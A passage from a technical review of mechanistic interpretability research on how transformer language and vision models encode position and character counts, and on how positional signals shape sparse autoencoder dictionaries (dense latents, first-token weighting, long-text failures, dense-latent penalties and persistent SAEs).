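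Later heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the newline tokens. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count of $i$ aligns with a width slightly greater than $i$, and the head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a fine estimate of the characters remaining. Like the look-back proposed for GPT-2's helix, this mechanism requires a curved representation.

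The account also implied a way to disrupt the model's line breaking. In code diffs, the string "@@" marks a place where a line count may restart, and some of the heads attend to it as they would to a newline. Inserting it into the prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings. Most had moderate effects. The most disruptive ones, mainly code delimiters, also tended to draw more attention.

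### Range latents in open rotary models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the correlational part of the study on models with known encodings. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newline at the right place, and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

| Model | Positional encoding | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ (layer) |
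|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rotary | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) |
| Qwen3-8B | Rotary | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) |
| Pythia-160m | Rotary | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) |
| GPT-2 | Learned table | 12.3–19.7%, all sizes | 0.363 (6) |

GPT-2 receives absolute position embeddings at the input but is still the worst at this task, which suggests that they help little with counting characters in a line. T-Tech's researchers attribute the gap mainly to training data. The two Pythia models are further evidence that a decodable signal may go unused, since the smaller one has a slightly higher probe score but predicts the newline only a little more than half as often as the larger one.

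The researchers took public dictionaries for the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 and ranked latents by how much their average activation varied across character counts. Latent 126269 in Llama peaks at about 62 characters, and latent 44341 in Gemma peaks at about 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line. Projecting the average activations onto the directions of the selected latents preserves the curve well in Llama and Gemma, but less well in GPT-2.

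Rotary models therefore do have range latents, but it is less certain what these particular latents track. With a single line width of 150, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, so a latent that peaks at a count of 62 could equally be responding to 88 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this confound by varying the width. The confound may matter here because the best layers are later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a model could have computed the remaining space by then.

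Sun and colleagues would probably have missed these latents, because they tested only dense latents and because ρ is zero for a response that rises and falls symmetrically over the line. A search by variance easily finds latents that respond over narrow ranges, and can also find those that track position steadily.

### Vision transformers with added and rotary position

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* compares the two encodings in nine models that split an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Four add a learned vector to each patch at the input, as GPT-2 does with tokens. Four use rotary encoding, with half of each head's rotations set by the patch's row and half by its column. The ninth uses both.

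In the models with added vectors, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary of 3,840 latents on the stream entering the third of twelve blocks. For each patch position, they kept the latent most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. This left only 18 to 24 distinct latents per model, with 20 in the main one. Nine row latents and nine column latents among those 20 each cover one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and together they tile the grid. In the main model, setting the row latents to zero lowers a probe's $R^2$ for the row from 0.99 to about 0.51 and barely changes its $R^2$ for the column.

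The researchers tested whether the classifier uses these latents by exchanging them between patches. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back so that only the chosen latents changed. As a control, they gave each patch the latents of the same patch in another image, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by at most 0.7 points. Giving each patch the latents of a different patch in the same image, which scrambles the positions they indicate, lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the control in the three models they could test. The control also used realistic latent values but kept the positions correct, so the extra loss must come from the wrong positions. This is stronger evidence of use than any experiment on Gemma's trackers provides.

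Some position information lies outside the latents. A probe could still identify the exact patch 57 to 93% of the time when the latents were set to zero and the reconstruction error was added back, compared with 0.5% by chance.

The researchers found no latents in the rotary models that tracked position as selectively as those in the other models. They scored selectivity by dividing a latent's mean activation in its most active row by its mean over the whole grid, and did the same for columns. The position latents in the other models averaged between 5.2 and 9.8, while the most selective latents in the rotary models reached at most 3.4. The dictionaries were also poorly suited to interventions. In one rotary model, replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised a measure of spatial structure by up to 0.214 before the researchers edited any latent, compared with about 0.06 in two models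 with added position vectors.

That measure is the rank correlation between how similar two patches' activations are and how close the patches are on the grid. The researchers compute it after shuffling the image content among the patches, so that only position can produce the correlation. When they switched off all rotations in only the first six blocks, later blocks rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost structure. Models with added position vectors did not recover after losing their position latents, because no later block supplies the position again.

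Nearby patches can resemble one another without encoding exactly where they are, and absolute position recovered less well. When the researchers switched off only the row or only the column rotations, the probe for that coordinate recovered 21 to 47% of its normal above-chance accuracy by the last block.

In the model with both encodings, switching off the rotations raised probe accuracy for exact position at the fifth of the twelve blocks from 85.1% to 88.6%, but cut classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The added position vectors kept position available to a probe but could not replace what the rotations did inside attention.

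### Landmarks in text and images

The difference between Gemma and the rotary vision models could arise partly because text provides better cues to position. In a language model, the causal mask and the BOS token mark the start of the text. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so every patch attends to the whole image, and only border patches lack neighbours on one side. Probes at the fifth block identify the row or column of border patches with 95 to 100% accuracy, compared with 14 to 56% for central patches.

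The start of a text has a similar effect in rotary language models, where absolute position affects attention most in the first 25 tokens. A model can also recognise full stops and newlines anywhere in a text from the tokens themselves, and latents that track position within a sentence, paragraph or line depend on these rather than on absolute position. Of the latents Sun and colleagues found, only those that track position from the start of the text correspond to the rows and columns of an image.

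The lack of a BOS token is a weaker explanation than it might seem, because vision transformers have other tokens that can play a similar role. They have a class token, and some have extra tokens called registers, none of which has a position in the image. The model leaves the keys of these tokens unrotated but still rotates each patch's query by its coordinates. An unrotated key therefore acts like BOS at position 0, and its attention score can vary with the patch's absolute position. In DINOv3, a rotary model with four registers, blocking attention from the patches to these tokens lowered the measure of spatial structure at the fifth block from 0.95 to 0.19. Probes still identified border patches 72 to 91% of the time across the four models, so the border remains the main source of absolute position.

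DINOv3 also shows that a rotary vision model can hold a lot of information about absolute position. *INSID3* (2026), a study of image segmentation, compares a marked patch in one image with every patch in another. In DINOv3's output, the marked patch is highly similar to patches at the same absolute location, whatever they show, and removing the positional component improves keypoint matching across images. The effect is much weaker in the earlier DINOv2, which adds learned position vectors. *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that DINOv3's switch to rotary encoding was ostensibly meant to keep position out of the features. On 45 microscope images, *AutoRASOR* (2026) found that DINOv3's edge patches resembled other edge patches, more strongly in later layers than in layer 5.

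No DINOv3 latent scored above 1.8 at the fifth block, the one searched, which may have been too early to catch this component at its strongest. But the spatial structure there was already 0.95, so the dictionary had a strong position signal to represent. Either its latents represented that signal broadly, or much of it stayed in the reconstruction error.

### A score that favours narrow latents

The selectivity score would overlook a latent like those in Gemma. The table compares this score with the rank correlation for four invented latents, based on their average activation in each of the 14 rows.

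| Activation across the rows | Selectivity | Rank correlation with row |
|---|---|---|
| Only in row 7 | 14 | −0.03 |
| Equal in rows 7 and 8, zero elsewhere | 7 | 0 |
| Zero in the top half, then rising steadily | 3.7 | 0.94 |
| Rising steadily from row 1 to row 14 | 1.9 | 1 |

The researchers treat a selectivity above about 6 as concentrated. A latent that rises across the whole image scores 1.9, and one member of an antipodal pair centred on the middle of the image scores 3.7. The best scores in the rotary model they examined most closely range from 1.3 to 3.4, depending on the block and the axis. Such latents would produce roughly these scores, but so would latents with a mild preference for some part of the image, so the scores neither establish nor rule out dense position latents. The firing rate does not distinguish the two kinds either. The narrow position latents in the models with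 added vectors fire on 14 to 31% of tokens and would count as dense in Gemma, because just two rows make up a seventh of the grid.

The dictionary's poor reconstruction is a separate problem that makes edits unreliable, but a researcher can still measure how a latent varies with position. The amount of training data may also matter. The dictionaries for the models with added vectors were trained on 20,000 images, or about 3.9 million tokens, while Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 1 billion tokens. If the rotary dictionaries had the same small training set, they may have missed latents that a longer run would find.

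### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Applying the rank-correlation test to the rotary vision dictionaries would be the easiest way to find out how much of the difference comes from the choice of score. The researchers already shuffle the image content among patches, so position is not confounded with content. They could project the activations onto every latent's decoder direction and correlate the result with row, column and distance from the nearest border. Distance from the border is needed because a signal that rises from the border to the middle and falls again has no correlation with row. The models with added vectors and shuffled position labels would serve as controls. If many directions passed the threshold of 0.4 in the rotary models, the apparent absence of position latents would be largely due to the selectivity score.

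If none did, the next experiment would be to train small rotary language models on the same text, with and without the causal mask and with and without BOS, and then train a dictionary on each with the same settings. The unmasked models would learn to fill in missing words. Trackers of distance from the start that appeared only with the mask would suggest that the mask causes them, while any that disappeared when BOS was removed would probably depend on BOS as a landmark. Comparing Gemma directly with an image model cannot separate these two causes, because the models also differ in data, training objective and dictionary.

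Either result would leave open whether Gemma uses its trackers. The exchange of latents between patches is a good design for testing this. At layer 5, one could exchange the sentence trackers' activations between tokens at different distances from the last full stop. The control would exchange them between tokens at the same distance in different texts, and both exchanges would add the reconstruction error back. If the model uses the trackers to end sentences, the first exchange should change the probability of a full stop much more than the control. The edit would probably have to cover several neighbouring layers, since later attention can rebuild the signal from the full stops in the text.

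## How position crowds and confounds a dictionary

Position latents in a sparse dictionary take the place of active latents that could describe the text. A dictionary trained on short texts can fail on longer ones. The first token's outsized activation can dominate training, and reconstruction error rises with position in the text. Content latents also partly encode position, which misleads anyone who correlates, labels or matches them.

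### Active latents spent on position

Bloom's dictionary for GPT-2's input layer has about 50 position latents, or 0.2% of its 24,576. Position takes up a larger share of the latents active on each token, because every token has a position and so nearly every token needs at least one position latent. In a TopK dictionary with 32 active latents per token, one position latent takes up 3.1% of them and three take up 9.4%. With 20 active latents, the shares are 5% and 15%. An L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, not their number. In the earlier example of a token vector of length 3 and a position vector of length 4, position accounts for 57% of the penalty.

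In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries in several ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the same three latents were always the densest. One fires more and more towards the end of the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another fires more and more towards the start, apart from the first position, and is active on about 35%. The third marks the first token and is active on about 30%. Together they account for an average of 1.05 active latents per token, or 3.3% of a budget of 32. Latents for narrow ranges of positions would add to this.

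The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens are only 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of the first-token latent's activations must fall on other tokens. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token, but elsewhere it is mostly much smaller and has no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these small values are interference from activations that happen to point slightly along the first-token direction.

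The budget also affects when position latents fire. Gao and colleagues suspect that the two position trackers would fire on more tokens if TopK did not cut off their weaker activations. If so, a tracker is silent wherever enough other latents have larger activations, and its firing depends on content even if the direction it reads does not. A JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, so other latents cannot silence it in this way.

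In Gemma 2 2B, position trackers belong to a larger group of dense latents, each of which fires on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues counted 21 dense latents tied to the next token's first letter. These make up 20% of the dense latents at that layer, so there are about 105 in total, and on average more than ten of them are active per token.

### Texts longer than the training length

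The reconstruction error of Bloom's input-layer dictionary rises sharply after position 127, the last position it was trained on, until it is well above the error from a random vector of similar norm. The dictionary has no latents for the later rows of $W_{\text{pos}}$, so it cannot reconstruct them. Those rows also overlap with directions that existing latents read, so latents fire when they should not. Latents for early positions become active at late ones, and token latents that were steady within the training range become noisy. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a text.

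The error is probably too large to come from missing latents alone. Let $x = e + p$, where the token vector $e$ and the position vector $p$ are nearly perpendicular. Leaving out $p$ gives a squared error of $\lVert p\rVert^2$, which is less than $\lVert x\rVert^2$. A random vector of the same length as $x$ is nearly perpendicular to it, which gives an error of about $2\lVert x\rVert^2$. A dictionary that does worse than that must be adding vectors that do not belong. These could come from latents that fire wrongly, or from the decoder's bias, which may include an average position vector from the training range.

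On the ideal circle with a period of 512, a latent that covers positions 24 to 56 would fire again at positions 536 to 568, because the position vectors there are the same. No position latent would fire between about positions 140 and 500. The real curve is less regular and also advances along the helix's third direction, so the actual firing pattern is messier.

Brief further training on longer texts might fix the problem, though the dictionary would probably also need more position latents. At the input, where the position vector is known exactly, a researcher can avoid further training by replacing $W_{\text{pos}}[t]$ with a row from inside the training range, running the dictionary, and swapping the correct row back into the reconstruction. If the error stayed low at late positions, the position vectors would account for the whole failure.

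Position is a less certain explanation for the same failure in deeper layers. The stream's norm is about ten times as large there as at the input, so the original position vector is a small part of it. The failure could instead arise because the encoder has learned to separate overlapping features only for the activations it saw in training, and long texts produce unfamiliar activations for many reasons. However, the norm is a poor measure of position's influence, since much of it may come from a vector that all tokens share. Song and Zhong subtracted the overall mean and found that position still dominated the strongest direction at layer 8 on web text. The dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on 64-token texts at that layer may therefore have the same weakness from position 64 onwards.

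Dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem to break down on long texts. The position signals that attention creates could explain this, because they change quickly at first and then flatten out. For a head with $e^b = 10$, the attention weight on BOS is down to 0.07 at position 128 and falls only another 0.06 by position 1,000, so training a dictionary on 128-token texts covers most of the signal's range. Rotary models can still have trouble with long texts for other reasons. For example, TinyLlama's position averages shift beyond its training length.

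### The first token's weight in training

Gao and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so a single token can dominate training. The table gives the first token's share of the total squared length of a text's vectors, assuming every other vector has length 1. Ruscio and colleagues measured the ratio of 14 in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

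| Text length | First token 10 times as long | First token 14 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 61% | 76% |
| 128 tokens | 44% | 61% |
| 1,024 tokens | 9% | 16% |

Longer training texts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Gao and colleagues instead subtract each activation's mean entry from it and scale the result to length 1, which gives the first token the same weight as any other. They believe this equal weighting is one of the main effects of the scaling.

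In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) divide all activations by one fixed number, which leaves their relative sizes across tokens unchanged. To keep the first token from dominating, they leave out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. For dictionaries trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also leave out the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, which are identical in every document and have much larger activations than the rest.

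When training a dictionary, it would be safer to drop position 0 whatever token is there than to drop only BOS. Peng and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary word at position 0 becomes an attention sink when BOS is missing. A dictionary trained without position 0 has had no training on the first token's activation, so experiments that replace the stream with its reconstruction should leave that position unchanged.

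Replacing the first token's vector with a dictionary's reconstruction can harm the model's predictions even when the dictionary was trained on first tokens. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error relative to vector length is lower at the first position than at other positions. Yet in the layers where the first token's vector is very long, replacing it with its reconstruction harms predictions more than the same replacement does elsewhere. The difference in length may be part of the reason. If the first token's vector has length 10 and an ordinary token's has length 1, a relative squared error of 1% on the first token is an absolute squared error of 1, which equals the entire squared length of the ordinary vector. Any information about the word itself is a small part of the first token's vector, so a reconstruction can lose it and still have a low relative error.

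### Error that rises along the text

Gao and colleagues report that, apart from the first token, later tokens are harder for their dictionaries to reconstruct. They suggest that later tokens have more features because more text comes before them.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the error at each position for dictionaries with 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, on texts of 1,024 tokens with the special tokens excluded. In all three places they tested, the error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It then behaved differently in each:

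- For attention outputs, it kept rising but was nearly flat after 100 tokens.
- For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly.
- For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

They speculate that attention does more when there is a long preceding text, while MLPs mostly process short local patterns. The increase in the model's loss from using the reconstruction was too noisy to show a clear trend, though it seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens.

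Gemma uses rotary embeddings rather than a position table, so missing table rows cannot explain the rise in error. Error may be low at the start partly because the first activations vary little. A few latents could reconstruct the distinctive average activations of the first tokens in rotary models.

A TopK dictionary activates the same number of latents at position 5 as at position 500, so any extra features at the later position add to the error. A JumpReLU dictionary can activate more latents there. A plot of error by position is therefore easier to interpret next to a plot of L0, the number of active latents, by position.

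Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, offer more direct evidence that context is part of the cause. They trained ordinary dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and then added a correction to each reconstruction based on the latents that were active $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau}).$$

Here $w_\tau$ holds one fitted weight per latent, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The correction removed part of the error on held-out text, and it helped less as the lag grew. Latent activations from shuffled documents, made by joining sentences from different sources, gave no improvement. A pure position signal should have helped on shuffled documents too, if the sequences were aligned by position. The missing information is more likely to be the subject or style of the document, which a token-by-token dictionary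 has to rebuild at every token.

### Latents that mix position and content

Latents often respond to both the text and where it occurs. One measure of this is the share of a latent's variance that position explains:

$$V_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\!\big(\mathbb{E}[f_i \mid t]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the latent's mean activation at each position, with every position counted equally. For example, suppose a latent's input before the ReLU, which can be negative, has a mean of 2 in the first half of the text and 0 in the second half, with a variance of 1 at every position. The overall mean is 1, so the position means have a variance of 1. The total variance is $1 + 1 = 2$, and position explains 50% of it.

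The ReLU can change the share of variance that position explains. Its output is never negative, so if the mean activation is 0 in the second half, the activation is always 0 there and has no variance. If the mean is still 2 and the variance 1 in the first half, the average variance within positions is 0.5, and the share rises to 67%.

In GPT-2's input-layer dictionary, nearly every latent's share should be close to 0 or 1. Deeper dictionaries have latents with intermediate shares, such as latent 16021 at layer 8, which fires on some early tokens and almost never later. Even when position has no effect, chance produces a share of about $1/N$ when the estimate uses $N$ texts, or 1% for 100 texts. Shuffling the position labels measures this baseline. The same formula works for boundary-relative position, with $t$ as the distance from the last full stop or newline.

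A shared position trend makes unrelated latents correlate. If two latents follow the same trend and are otherwise independent, their correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{V_a V_b}.$$

If position explains 50% of the variance in each of two latents, and the latents follow the same positional trend but are otherwise uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.5. If position explains 15%, the correlation is 0.15, which would be highly significant on a sample of a million tokens. If the trends run in opposite directions, the correlation is negative. Subtracting each latent's mean at every position before computing the correlation removes the effect.

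An automatic labeller can also mislabel a positional latent, because it is usually given short excerpts in which the latent fires strongly, without the position of each token. Documents tend to open with titles, dates and names, so a latent for early positions could easily be labelled "headlines". Gao and colleagues' labelling method checks for this by inserting a padding token at the start of the text, which moves every token along by one place, and testing whether the latent's response changes. This should expose a latent for the first token, but probably not one that covers positions 40 to 70. A shift of 50 or 100 tokens would be a better test for wide ranges.

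Matching latents between two dictionaries by correlation has the same problem. Matching them by direction can also fail, because two dictionaries trained from different random starting points may represent the same dense subspace with different latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the subspace spanned by latents active on more than 10% of tokens is stable across random starting points, but the individual latents are not. If one dictionary has two perpendicular latents in a plane and the other has the same two turned by 45 degrees, the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one and a latent in the other is 0.71, though both pairs span the same plane. Comparing the subspaces avoids counting this as a failure to match.

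### Should training suppress dense latents?

The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that it depends only on the average firing rate, so one latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs the same as 400 that fire on 0.1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the rate. With $q_i$ as the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires and $q_0$ as a chosen scale, the penalty is proportional to

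$$\sum_i q_i\left(1 + \frac{q_i}{q_0}\right).$$

For rare latents, this is almost the same as the usual penalty. With $q_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 10% higher than usual for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and five times the usual for one that fires on 40%.

The experiments used dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely removed the dense latents, and reconstruction was only slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0. Interpretability scores measured how well a language model could predict each latent's activations on new excerpts, using an explanation it had written of that latent. When weighted by how often each latent fires, the scores tended to be higher than for ordinary JumpReLU. Under this weighting, a latent active on 40% of tokens counts as much as 400 latents that are each active on 0.1%.

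McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a stronger version of the idea in public dictionaries for the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The residual stream dictionaries have no latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents are slightly easier to interpret.

Sun and colleagues argue instead that many dense latents reflect signals that are themselves dense. Their main evidence is the retraining test, and they also found that longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Lieberum and colleagues offer some independent support. When they widened Gemma Scope dictionaries from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, most latents fired less often, but a group of very frequent ones remained.

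Neither view covers every dense latent. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of those they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Gao and colleagues showed that training settings can also produce dense latents. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, dictionaries with 512 active latents per token had many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret.

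*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which describes the penalty, warns that it may just split one uninterpretable latent into several. A reader objected that dense latents might be the basis of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could move a dictionary further from the model's own features while raising its interpretability scores. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible, and that they had released the penalty as an idea for others to try.

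The effect of splitting a position latent depends on the shape of the position signal. With $q_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.0 for one latent that fires on 40% of tokens and 0.8 in total for four latents that each fire on 10%, so dividing a position signal into ranges lowers the penalty. Latents can divide a curve like GPT-2's this way because each stretch has its own direction. Along a straight line, a latent's input rises or falls steadily, so the latent can switch on past a threshold but can't select a stretch in the middle. It can fire less often only if its threshold rises, which leaves position unreconstructed at most tokens, or if its firing also depends on content. A penalty on dense latents could therefore turn a clean position tracker into several latents that mix position with content.

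Gemma 3's dictionaries would be a good test of this. Dense position trackers like those in Gemma 2 cannot appear there, because no latent fires often enough. If the stream still holds the signal, it must be in narrower latents, in mixed ones or in the reconstruction error. Probing the error for position and measuring the distribution of $V_i$ over the latents would show which. Until someone runs that test, the higher interpretability scores are weak evidence that the penalty improves how a dictionary represents position.

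### What the training objective imposes

The training objective causes some odd behaviour in dictionaries, whatever the model does. Dorrell proves that a signal along a line needs at most two latents, and that one is enough if the signal is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens. If it is above its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the optimum is a pair of latents with opposite directions.

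The decoder's bias explains the threshold. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the L1 penalty for data along a single line is the total distance from the bias, so the best bias is the median. A feature that marks the first token of a sentence is zero at most tokens, so its median is zero and it needs one latent. A signal that rises steadily through the text has its median in the middle, so it needs two latents, one for each side, and neither can be active on more than 50% of tokens. This fits the densities Sun and colleagues observed.

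Gao and colleagues also found opposite pairs among their densest latents, including one containing the first-token latent, but they suspected an optimisation failure in which the less dense latent cancels spurious activations of the denser one. The two explanations may apply to different pairs. Dorrell's explanation fits a signal that varies steadily in both directions from a typical value. The first-token signal is an extreme value at one position in 64, so a single latent should be optimal for it, and the cancelling explanation is more plausible for that pair.

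The pairs disappear in dictionaries that use AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones. This frees one dictionary slot per pair but little of the active budget, because the two latents in a pair rarely fire together.

The objective can also mix position with content when the model keeps them apart, because it rules out a latent that fires only while another latent with a different direction is active. Suppose one latent covers the first ten positions and another responds to headlines, which occur only there. Training can lower the loss by adding the position vector to the headline latent's direction and silencing the position latent on headlines, which leaves gaps in its coverage. This is an example of feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. The headline latent's direction then contains position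 even if the model stores position and content in perpendicular subspaces, so a mixed latent is not enough to show that the model mixes them.

Dorrell's conditions can also be used to check whether a dictionary suits a set of texts. Among 3,700 of the more active latents in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition on web text similar to the training data. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the dictionary to code, to French and German Wikipedia, or to activations from other layers, and they increased with distance from layer 8. The same check on positions beyond 127 would show whether the dictionary suits long texts as poorly as it suits a new language. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they apply less directly to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, which use an L0 penalty.

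### Handling position separately

The simplest way to keep position out of a dictionary is to subtract from each activation the average activation at its position before training, then add it back after decoding. At GPT-2's input this works exactly, since the averages are the rows of $W_{\text{pos}}$ plus a constant. It would free the 50 position latents and the active budget they use, and it would remove the length failure if the researcher supplied all 1,024 rows.

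In deeper layers, subtraction removes only the average effect of position. Latent 16021 would still depend on both position and content, and the residual stream would still encode distance from the last full stop. The method is also less useful in rotary models, where position averages are much smaller.

Another approach, which Sun and colleagues suggest for new designs, is to reserve separate capacity for dense directions. *Gemma Scope 2* does something related in some of its transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. These transcoders have a skip connection, a learned linear map from input to output, alongside the sparse latents. The skip connection models the linear part of the MLP without using latents, and McDougall and colleagues found that it reduced the error at a given L0.

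A full skip connection would be useless in an ordinary SAE because the target is the input, so the linear map could copy it. The map has to be restricted to a few directions. For GPT-2, about 30 would capture most of the position table, and the sparse latents could then handle the rest. But those directions also contain some information about words, which would disappear from the sparse part. Researchers would still have to interpret the dense part by other means, such as plotting it against position.

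A third approach is to build time into the dictionary. Luo and colleagues' persistent SAE gives each latent a state that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the latent's sparse activation at token $t$, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each latent. The decoder takes $h_t$ as input instead of $a_t$. A latent with a small $\lambda$ behaves like an ordinary one, while at $\lambda = 0.99$ the state takes about 69 tokens to halve. The dictionaries had 16,384 latents, with 20 newly active per token, and processed sequences of 256 tokens. Most latents ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. Reconstruction was competitive with that of ordinary dictionaries, even when Luo and colleagues limited the state to 20 active entries per token.

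Earlier designs fix the division in advance. Temporal SAEs assign some latents, 20% in Luo and colleagues' comparison, to information that should stay similar across neighbouring tokens. TFA uses attention to predict part of each activation from the preceding text and a sparse code for what is new. It has about 1 billion extra parameters, compared with 16,000 for the persistent SAE, but reconstructed activations less accurately at an equivalent budget.

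A latent with a persistent state could represent position. If it fires only at the first token, its state then decays in proportion to $\lambda^t$, which records the distance from the start without using the active budget again. A latent that fires at full stops could record the distance from the last full stop in the same way. Each would be a single latent with a simple description, unlike the row of latents that cover different position ranges in GPT-2.

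The same mechanism can also add a position trend that is not in the model. The state starts at zero, so a latent with a constant activation of 1 has a state of $1 - \lambda^t$ after $t$ tokens. With $\lambda = 0.99$, that is 0.10 after 10 tokens, 0.63 after 100 and 0.92 after 256. A slow latent for the topic of a document would seem to grow stronger through the first 200 tokens even if the topic never changed. Dividing the state by $1 - \lambda^t$ would correct for this. Computing $V_i$ for the slow latents with and without the correction would show how much of their dependence on position comes from the dictionary.
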